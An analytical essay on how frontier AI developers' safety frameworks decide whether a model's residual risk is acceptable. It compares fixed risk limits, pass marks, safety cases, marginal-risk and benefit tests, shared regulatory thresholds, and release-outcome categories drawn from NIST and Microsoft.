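"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve. Crossing a limit might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but the company would rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions. The paper describes regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limits. Using risk limits only to inform decisions seems right given the wide ranges in published risk models, but it lets a company decide that a high estimate is acceptable after seeing it.

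Researchers have since worked on the estimates, for example in the SaferAI models of cyberattacks and the proposed trigger for biological risk. Companies have done less. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they examined documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, or showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below that tolerance. So all twelve frameworks still lacked a stated limit on risk, which is the proposal's starting point. OpenAI still expresses its risk estimates as tiers of ability where it can.

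### "Sufficiently minimize"

Once a model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group must be confident that they do before it recommends release. If the group is unsure, it does not recommend release, which is an advantage over a process where a launch goes ahead unless somebody objects. The group can also consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

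The phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves open how much risk may remain. When OpenAI published the framework, it promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. But the framework gives none of the efficacy thresholds that staff have to set for each safeguard, and it describes its lists of safeguards as illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on ailabwatch, a blog that tracks AI companies, called the new version clearly better than the old one but complained that the sections on safeguards generally didn't mention a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

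In the invented example, the two estimates of the remaining risk were 0.0128 and 0.064 events a year. An advisory group could call either sufficiently low, and an outsider couldn't show that the group had broken the rule.

### Pass marks

A pass mark is a required score on a stated test. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Anyone with the test results can apply such a rule, and it is hard to reinterpret afterwards. Stelling and colleagues also rated each company's framework on whether it set numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, and no company scored more than 10 percent.

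A 1 percent limit on attack success is much stricter when it applies to an attacker's whole project than to a single try, so the rule has to state which it covers. It also has to specify the test questions and the testers' skill, since a company can lower the measured success rate by hiring less skilled testers.

OpenAI also sets pass marks in advance for its automated capability tests. A model that reaches one hasn't necessarily crossed the capability threshold, because the tests measure simpler skills as proxies for the capability itself.

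Companies can also remove thresholds they have set. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 didn't. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The thresholds may have been badly chosen, and a company should be able to correct such mistakes. But unless it publishes its reason, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a bad threshold or weakened its standards.

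### Safety cases

A developer can instead make release depend on an accepted safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments for frontier AI: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The developer can tailor a safety case to the particular model, and a reviewer can challenge each step. For example, a reviewer who doubts that a safety filter works in rare languages can ask for evidence that it does.

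Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases. Of the twelve companies in the 2025 assessment, which predates the framework's latest revision, Google DeepMind gave the best reasoning for why its safeguards matched its thresholds, but received only half marks. It wrote that its thresholds corresponded to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. It set no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, where the model itself is the source of danger, on the grounds that the thresholds were exploratory.

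A reviewer can find every step of a safety case convincing and still not know how much risk its conclusion allows, because "safe enough", like "sufficiently minimize", needs a stated limit. A safety case is a good way to organise evidence that a system meets a criterion, but the developer still needs to define that criterion.

### As low as reasonably practicable

One acceptance criterion in British safety law depends on the cost of further precautions. An operator must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The principle goes back to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. As Koessler and colleagues explain, industries usually combine it with two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below the lower limit needs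 no further work. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it meets the cost test.

The rule gives a company a reason to keep reducing risk after it has met a fixed limit, which the limit alone does not do. Suppose a stricter identity check costing $2 million a year would halve the restricted release's risk, from 0.0128 added events a year to 0.0064. If each event would do $1 billion of damage, the check would prevent $6.4 million of expected damage a year (0.0064 × $1 billion). The company would have to add it even though the release already meets the limit of 0.02. An equally effective measure costing $100 million a year would cost about sixteen times its benefit, and the company could argue that this was grossly disproportionate.

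The company could only argue this, because the phrase doesn't set a specific multiple. Critics call the principle vague, and some say it makes organisations too cautious and stifles innovation. It also relies on the same unreliable estimates as a risk limit, plus an estimate of the damage per event. Without the upper limit, the principle would be dangerous, because a company could keep a very large risk by showing that reducing it was very expensive.

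### The acceptance step in the European code

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI decide whether a risk is acceptable as a separate step, after estimating the risk and before going ahead. They define tiers of risk, allow a safety margin, and don't go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

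OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets these requirements and California's. OpenAI still treats the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. The new framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The upper two weapons tiers repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical biological thresholds almost word for word. The loss-of-control tiers are mostly exploratory, and manipulation has no worked-out tiers yet.

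A tier describes what a model can do, so the company still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards, and applies "appropriate safety margins". Its example is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests can't rule this out. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how far below the limit an estimate has to be.

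If the residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", a phrase from the older framework. This is circular, because the acceptable level is defined only as the level at which OpenAI has sufficiently minimized the risk.

The more useful part of the procedure is OpenAI's record of why it accepted a risk, which includes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. For instance, it might accept a cyber risk because a model can't attack hardened targets without human help, and note that a better scaffold could change this. Anyone reviewing the decision later could then see what the company had assumed.

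For models under the AI Act, OpenAI also has to reassess the risk and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk is "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that increases the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI doesn't commit to withdrawing or restricting the model during the reassessment, so a release can continue for a time on a justification that no longer holds.

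### A score for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria from 0 to 100 percent, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

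Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere on each criterion would score 54 percent.

| Area | Median | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

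Companies scored especially low on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and the highest score was Meta's 22 percent. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on quantifying their capability thresholds.

These scores measure documents, so a company can score well by promising a lot or badly by publishing little, however careful it is. The team points out that a company could also earn credit for a threshold that was far too high. Two of the judgements are also open to dispute because the standard comes from earlier work led by one of the paper's own authors, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. Several companies have changed their frameworks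 since, including Anthropic, whose version 2.2 the team assessed.

The broad finding holds despite these problems, because the team published the wording behind each score and readers can check it. An 18 percent score means that someone who has read the company's framework would struggle to predict what the company will do with a borderline model, not that the company is 18 percent safe.

The wording of acceptance criteria has also become a legal matter. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company can clearly break a promise to keep a success rate below 1 percent but can hardly break one to reduce risk "as appropriate," so the law gives cautious legal departments a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

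### How far the science excuses vague wording

Developers reply that the science is too young for fixed numbers. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in its September 2026 guidelines on training models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company said it was hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, saying that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

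Setting a numerical threshold before the test is reliable can do harm. OpenAI once retested models with their safeguards on, then decided that the method was flawed. If it had promised a fixed score on that test, it would have had to either meet a target that revealed little about the risk or publicly break its promise. Engineers also tend to improve whatever the test measures, but attackers aren't limited to that.

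The scores above are some evidence that the excuse applies more to analysing risks and setting limits than to governance. A framework that combined the best practice from every company would score only 39 percent for analysing risks and setting limits, so the whole industry seems to find this hard. For governance it would score 75 percent, while the typical company scores 20 percent and the highest scorer, Anthropic, 49 percent. Naming the person who signs, or writing that an approval ends when the filter changes, doesn't require new science. Good wording for much of this already exists somewhere in the industry, but no single company has adopted all of it.

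The reply therefore justifies the lack of a credible annual probability of catastrophe, but not leaving out how many tests a safeguard must pass, who must run them, and when the result expires. A developer can set these requirements in advance, say that the number of tests is provisional, and publish its reasons when it changes that number.

### One criterion rewritten

Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". The invented company might rewrite that rule for biological weapons as follows, using figures that are also invented.

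| Part | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of one-day projects in which a tester with basic biology training gets usable help with a task from a secret list, working against the complete system |
| Limit | 1 percent |
| Confidence | The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate must be below the limit |
| Evidence | At least 300 projects by the company's testers and 300 by outside testers, with both numbers fixed beforehand; each set must pass separately |
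| Unclear ability | If tests can't rule out that the model has reached High capability, the company treats it as High |
| Conditions | Access only through the company's servers and after an identity check, with the approved versions of the filter and monitor listed |
| Decider | One named executive, who signs the decision |
| Expiry | After six months, or immediately if the model, the safeguards or the access conditions change |

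The company derives this limit from the total risk it accepts, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Without safeguards the model would add 1.6 events a year, and the company accepts 0.02, so at most 1.25 percent of attempts may get through. Rounding down to 1 percent leaves a small safety margin, and the identity check adds to it by reducing the number of attempts. If no tester succeeds in 300 projects, the upper bound on the success rate is just under 1 percent and the model passes. The tests would take thirty people about four working weeks, which is expensive but affordable for a company that trains frontier models.

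OpenAI's sentence applies to a model that has reached High capability, so its effect depends on what the company does while it is unsure whether a model has reached that level. The company's record suggests caution, but it describes that caution as past practice rather than a rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it paused the work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and continued testing. Those may have been the right steps, but the company chose them as it went along. Under the rewritten rule, doubt about High capability triggers the full set of safeguard tests on the same day. Some harmless models will go through weeks of unnecessary testing as a result, because it is often hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

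Suppose the company's own testers fail in all 300 projects, while the outside testers succeed in 12 of their 300. The advisory group in OpenAI's system would consider how effective the safeguards were, but the framework has no rule for conflicting test results. It would allow the group to recommend release because the outside team's tasks were unrealistic, or to recommend against release because the company's testers weren't trying hard enough. The rewritten criterion blocks the release, because the outside team's 4 percent success rate is far above the limit. Pooling the results would give 12 successes in 600 projects, or 2 percent, which is still above the limit. If the outside test was faulty, the company can repair it and run it again, but it can't set the result aside on the day of the decision.

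A month after the release, engineers loosen the tested filter because it keeps blocking biology students. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in deployment conditions means the old report no longer reasonably applies. Somebody has to judge whether the change is significant, and the engineers who made it will probably think it isn't. Under the rewritten rule, the approval ends as soon as the filter changes, and the company has to restore the old filter or withdraw the model until the new filter passes.

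This strictness causes problems when a change makes the system safer. If a user finds a way past the filter on Friday and the engineers block it that evening, the approval ends even though the system is now safer. The company would then have a reason to delay the fix until the next round of tests. It could add an exception for changes that only make the filter block more. Engineers could make these changes immediately and test them within thirty days.

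## Comparing with rival models and with benefits

The rewritten criterion ignores what other companies sell. Suppose a rival already offers an equally able model whose safeguards let 10 percent of attackers through. The invented company would still have to hold back its own model if its safeguards let 2 percent through, even though anyone it turned away could go to the rival. A developer can avoid this by judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to existing risk, including the risk from other developers' models. A developer can also ask whether the benefits of a release outweigh its risk. Both approaches replace a fixed limit with a comparison, so the developer has to choose what to compare with.

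### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI allows itself to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. Such a release raises the risk in the world whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements in that area of capability, but only on three conditions:

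1. OpenAI assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition is the hardest to check. In the running example, 200 serious attempts a year would cause 1.6 added events if nothing stopped them. Suppose every attacker tries the rival's model first and, if that fails, tries the invented company's equally capable model.

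| Share of attackers the company's safeguards let through | Events a year if the two companies' safeguards fail independently | Events a year if the same attackers beat both |
|---|---|---|
| None (no release) | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1% | 0.174 | 0.160 |
| 9% | 0.290 | 0.160 |

A company that let its safeguards' failure rate rise from 1 to 9 percent would still be more protective than its rival, so it would meet the third condition. If the same attackers beat both companies' safeguards, the change doesn't increase the total number who succeed against at least one model. If the failures are independent, it raises that total by two thirds. To find out which is true, the company would have to test both sets of safeguards with the same attacks.

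Outside this clause, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement. As the framework is worded, the group could conclude that a rival's model had made a safeguard less worthwhile, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce it.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported. It may not survive OpenAI's rewriting of the framework.

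### Anthropic drops the implied pause

Anthropic used to promise more than this. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, each capability threshold required a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI governance research centre GovAI, that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

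A footnote weakened the promise. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor that threatened imminent catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. So the old policy had a marginal-risk clause too, though many readers seem to have missed it.

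Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, changed the structure.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Implied if Anthropic can't keep risk acceptable | No such commitment |
| Commitments | All framed as Anthropic's own, with the exception in the footnote | A modest set that Anthropic keeps whatever others do, and a stronger set it recommends to the whole industry |
| Effect of rivals | Anthropic starts from strong safeguards and may lower them if rivals do less | Anthropic starts lower and adds safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
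| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with both overall and marginal risk |

Anthropic still commits on its own to at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters, access controls and security. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. It now only recommends that the industry protect models against theft by states and that developers give, at certain thresholds, a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely.

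Reporting the overall risk next to the marginal risk is an improvement, because readers can see when a small addition comes on top of a large total. Anthropic could report that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still release its model on the grounds that its own share is small. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report that relies on this reasoning.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, from April, clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), but it does not restore the commitment to pause. Version 3.2 gave the trust more say over outside reviews, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 followed in July.

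### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they were low-risk, but a pass wasn't good evidence of high risk either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are out before such studies finish. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought that this would go against the policy's purpose.

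The last of these reasons supports a change of policy better than the first. If Anthropic can't tell how dangerous its own model is, comparing it with rivals' models doesn't help, because estimating marginal risk also requires a figure for those models. But a company that has promised something impossible will eventually have to break its promise or stop, and it's better to admit this beforehand.

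Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They say a company that can't build the safeguards in time could pause and fall behind, use the exception in the footnote, or openly drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because a company using the footnote would have a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They also say the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

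They still have serious objections. Without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. A real pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible warning, which might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't have the same effect. Some people now trust Anthropic less because it had let them believe that the promise was binding. Other companies could copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic also mostly writes and redacts those reports itself.

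Version 3 doesn't fully remove the incentive that made the footnote a concern. Anthropic can still justify a release by its marginal risk, so it still benefits from a low estimate of that risk. But the estimate now appears in public beside the total risk, where critics can challenge it.

### Why a lone pause might not help

The case for comparing a model with its rivals is strongest when attackers can switch to those rivals. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, one with safeguards that let 1 percent of attackers through and two with safeguards that let 10 percent through. If each attacker picks one model at random and sticks to it, an average of 7 percent get through, which gives 0.112 events a year. If the company with the stronger safeguards withdraws its model, all the attackers use the other two, and the rate rises by about 43 percent, to 0.16 events a year.

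The result changes if attackers are persistent. If every attacker tries all three models and the safeguards fail independently, 19.8 percent get through. If the careful company withdraws its model, 19 percent still do. The company gives up its whole market to reduce the risk by about 4 percent. It also loses revenue that could fund safety research and, as Anthropic argues, some influence over how other developers behave.

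A company can pause for a while without such losses. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account.

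So a company can pause alone for some weeks, though it loses something by doing so. Neither example shows that a company could survive a two-year pause, which a fixed limit might require if the safeguards proved very hard to build.

### Five small additions

One argument against comparison is that every release can look acceptable while total risk keeps growing. Suppose all existing sources, including current AI models, cause 0.2 events a year, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 10 percent to the risk at the time of its release.

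| Release | Risk added (events a year) | Total afterwards | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.020 | 0.220 | 10% |
| Second | 0.022 | 0.242 | 21% |
| Third | 0.024 | 0.266 | 33% |
| Fourth | 0.027 | 0.293 | 46% |
| Fifth | 0.029 | 0.322 | 61% |

Five additions of 10 percent multiply the baseline by 1.1⁵, or about 1.61. After eight releases the risk has more than doubled, even though each developer can accurately report that it added only a tenth. The allowance also grows, because each release raises the baseline for the next. The invented company's fixed limit of 0.02 events would allow the first release and block the second. But with a fixed limit for each release, five developers could still add 0.02 each, or 50 percent in all, unless the total is limited.

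The risks added by successive releases don't always accumulate. A sixth model that is no more capable and no easier to misuse than five others gives attackers little they don't already have, apart from another set of safeguards to try to get past. Risk is more likely to accumulate across frontier releases, since developers usually release a new model because it can do more than the old ones.

OpenAI's condition that a developer announce the change publicly wouldn't stop the series, although outsiders could add up the increases in risk if the announcements gave figures. The condition that it stay more protective than one rival wouldn't either, because a developer with slightly better safeguards can still add its 10 percent. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company's, and lower them again if that company became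 more careless.

The remaining condition, that overall risk mustn't meaningfully increase, depends on the starting point. Suppose "meaningfully" means by more than 15 percent. All five releases pass if OpenAI measures from the latest baseline, but the second fails if it measures from the original one, because risk has then risen 21 percent. The framework specifies neither a percentage nor a baseline date. OpenAI could fix a date, as it does with 2021 in its High threshold for biology.

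Even then, the clause applies only when OpenAI adjusts its safeguards because of a rival. A more capable model with the usual safeguards falls under the ordinary "sufficiently minimize" test, which sets no limit on total risk.

### Benefits in medical-device safety

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, lets manufacturers weigh risks against benefits, but they must first compare each residual risk with criteria set in advance. If a risk doesn't meet the criteria and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer may gather evidence on whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. If they don't, the manufacturer can change the device or narrow its use. Otherwise the risk stays unacceptable. The manufacturer must also judge the overall residual risk from all hazards together, so it can't pass a device merely because each individual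 risk looked tolerable.

An implanted defibrillator, for example, sometimes gives a painful shock that the patient didn't need. If engineers have made these shocks as rare as they can, a manufacturer can still justify the device by the deaths it prevents in patients with dangerous heart rhythms. The standard counts benefits to health, including public health, but not the manufacturer's profit.

The invented release failed because its risk was 0.064 events a year and the limit was 0.02. A company following the medical procedure couldn't yet consider the benefits, because restricting access would reduce the risk to 0.0128. It would have to release the model with restricted access. A company that started with the benefits might never have considered restricting access.

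Now suppose that no such restriction is practical. At $1 billion of damage per event, the expected harm is $64 million a year. Users would gain $500 million, which exceeds the harm, but a rival's model already provides 90 percent of that gain. The new model therefore adds only $50 million, which is less than the harm. A developer that counts only the risk its model adds beyond that of rival models must count benefits in the same way, which is easy to forget when the benefits are the reason for building the model.

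The more serious difference is who bears the risk. A patient with a defibrillator gets both the benefit and the risk, and can refuse the operation. Most victims of a pathogen made with a model's help would never have used the model or agreed to the risk, while much of the gain goes to the model's customers and the company's shareholders. Some benefits, such as new medicines, do spread widely. Cyber defence is closer to the medical case, because a hospital that hackers might attack with the model can use the same model to find its own weaknesses first. But a hospital that lacks access to the model, or staff with the skills to use it, bears the risk without getting the benefit.

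A benefit test therefore makes more sense for AI if someone other than the developer weighs the benefits against the harms and counts harm to bystanders in full. The test also shouldn't rely on averages alone. A medical device usually harms one patient at a time, so its maker can learn from early injuries and correct the design, but an AI developer might not get that chance if its model helps cause a pandemic.

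### Shared thresholds

If careful developers can't hold back releases because careless ones won't, the obvious remedy is a threshold that applies to all developers. The heads of both companies proposed versions of such a threshold on 30 November 2026, a few hours apart.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for American legislation. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might get there first, but he wants the pace to slow. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes all five:

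- Developers assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release, and publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models, and the authorities can block those whose risk is unacceptable to society.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
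- The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

The fifth principle would make the "if-then" structure of the old Responsible Scaling Policy law, enforced by someone outside the company. It also partly answers Williams and Freund, who argued in the spring that a company blaming a collective problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

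In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. They argued that shared standards would stop cautious companies from losing ground. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

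One such detail is the yardstick, for which OpenAI favours perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

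Both plans would weaken the excuse that a rival is doing worse, but neither limits total risk. Ten developers, each at a shared limit of 0.02 events a year, would together still add 0.2 events a year.

Critics disagree about whether the proposals are too weak or too strong. *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post by the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh but understandable, since OpenAI gives no number and lets the limits rise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports audits and embedded evaluators but doubts that they would have any real power. He argues that a company could game a mandatory risk report, and notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another as its own policy. He also wants Amodei to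 say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show how much his opposition to a pause depends on concern about rivals and how much on his belief that companies can build AI safely.

Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who calls Amodei's plan a very dangerous idea. He says everything would depend on a regulator whom nobody has "aligned", and that large laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's rules would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups wouldn't face them at first. But someone would have to decide what counts as matching safety, and the rules would bind the companies that know most about frontier models.

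## The three outcomes and the conditions attached to them

A developer may compare its risk estimate with a fixed limit, a rival's model or the expected benefits. In each case, it then has to tell its staff whether to release the model, release it with constraints or block it.

| Outcome | When it applies | What it permits | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Residual risk meets the acceptance criterion for the release as proposed | The proposed release, with the tested safeguards running | The estimate and its range, the criterion, the evidence, who accepted the risk, and which assumptions the approval depends on |
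| Release with constraints | Residual risk meets the criterion only under added restrictions | The restricted release and nothing wider | All of the above, plus the estimate without the restrictions and the full text of each condition |
| Block | Residual risk fails the criterion under every restriction the developer can enforce, or the evidence is too weak to tell | Further work on the model and its safeguards, if that work is itself safe enough | The reason for the failure, and either what must change or a statement that the decision is final |

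The line between shipping and shipping with constraints can look arbitrary, because every release of a dangerous model depends on safeguards. A practical test is whether the decision narrows what the product team asked for. A release to vetted customers only is constrained if the team proposed open access, but unconstrained if it proposed vetted customers from the start. The risk is the same either way, but a team that asked for open access is waiting for the restriction to end, and somebody will have to resist the team.

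A model usually has several risk estimates, which can point to different outcomes. For example, it might pass on biological weapons and fail on cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly treat risks separately, and that it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Traditional risk management sometimes allows an organisation to accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much, a principle called "globally at least equivalent". An AI developer could then use a strong biological filter to justify a weak cyber filter, but the biological filter would not protect a hospital from hackers. It is safer to base the decision on the worst result, and to constrain or block the model until that risk is acceptable too.

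### Two older procedures

US government agencies make a similar decision about their computer systems. Before an agency can put a system into operation, a senior manager called the authorising official must decide whether the security and privacy risk is acceptable. The procedure comes from SP 800-37, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2021) explains it in its frequently asked questions. The official can issue four types of decision. One covers protections that several systems share, and another covers systems that a different agency has already approved. For an agency's own new system, the official either authorises it or denies authorisation.

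Every approval is conditional, so conditional approval has no category of its own. Each approval lasts for a fixed period and comes with terms that restrict how the owner may run the system. The official continually checks that the owner keeps to the terms, and can withdraw the approval if the owner breaks them or the risk rises too far. An agency with a robust monitoring programme can replace the end date with a schedule of reviews.

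NIST rules out interim authorisations. An official may approve a short test of a system in its real environment before all the protections are in place, but this approval also has an end date. If the official denies authorisation to a system that is already running, all activity stops. The official or a representative then works with the owner on a plan to correct the deficiencies, and the owner can resubmit the system.

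Microsoft divided the outcomes differently for its own software. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the release chapter of the company's Security Development Lifecycle as it stood in 2012, describes a Final Security Review with three main results:

- **Passed.** The team has corrected every issue that the review found.
- **Passed with exceptions.** The team couldn't meet some requirements, but has agreed on an acceptable compromise with its security adviser. The adviser identifies the exceptions, and the team logs them and corrects them in the next release.
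- **Escalated.** The two sides can't agree, so the adviser can't approve the project and the team can't release it. The team has to fix what it can or ask higher management to decide, on the basis of a report that describes the risk and the reason for the escalation.

An exception is for an unmet requirement, such as a test that the team didn't run. It isn't supposed to cover a known vulnerability, since no release can pass the review with one, even one rated low. This rule may have been applied less strictly in practice, because the same chapter also tells teams to log "security issues not addressed in the current release".

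A government approval ends on a set date, while a Microsoft exception lasts until the next release. An end date suits AI better, because a frontier developer's next release may come within months but will probably be a different model, and the old one can stay on sale with the problem unfixed. Microsoft's third result is also weaker than a denial. The adviser stops the release, but an executive with a business reason to ship can still allow it.

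### How AI developers divide the outcomes

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can respond to a model's safeguards in three ways. If it is confident that they sufficiently minimize the risk, it can recommend release. It can ask for further evaluation of how well they work. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend changing the deployment conditions or adding or improving safeguards.

The last finding, that the safeguards are "insufficient", covers two different outcomes. The company may be able to release the model that week if the group recommends restricting it to vetted customers, but might have to hold it for months if the group recommends a better filter. Someone who reads only the finding can't tell which has happened.

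None of the three findings is that the model shouldn't be released at all. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a High-capability model without sufficient safeguards, so a model that no safeguard can make safe enough should stay blocked. But after a failure, the group's task is to recommend a way to make the release acceptable, and it tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This gives the product team an answer it can act on, but it may also make it harder for the group to conclude that there is no remedy.

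Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety framework, offers a similar choice. Once staff have assessed the residual risk, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can request more testing or information, require more mitigations or improvements, or approve the model. Meta (2026) said in April that the new version strengthens how it makes deployment decisions.

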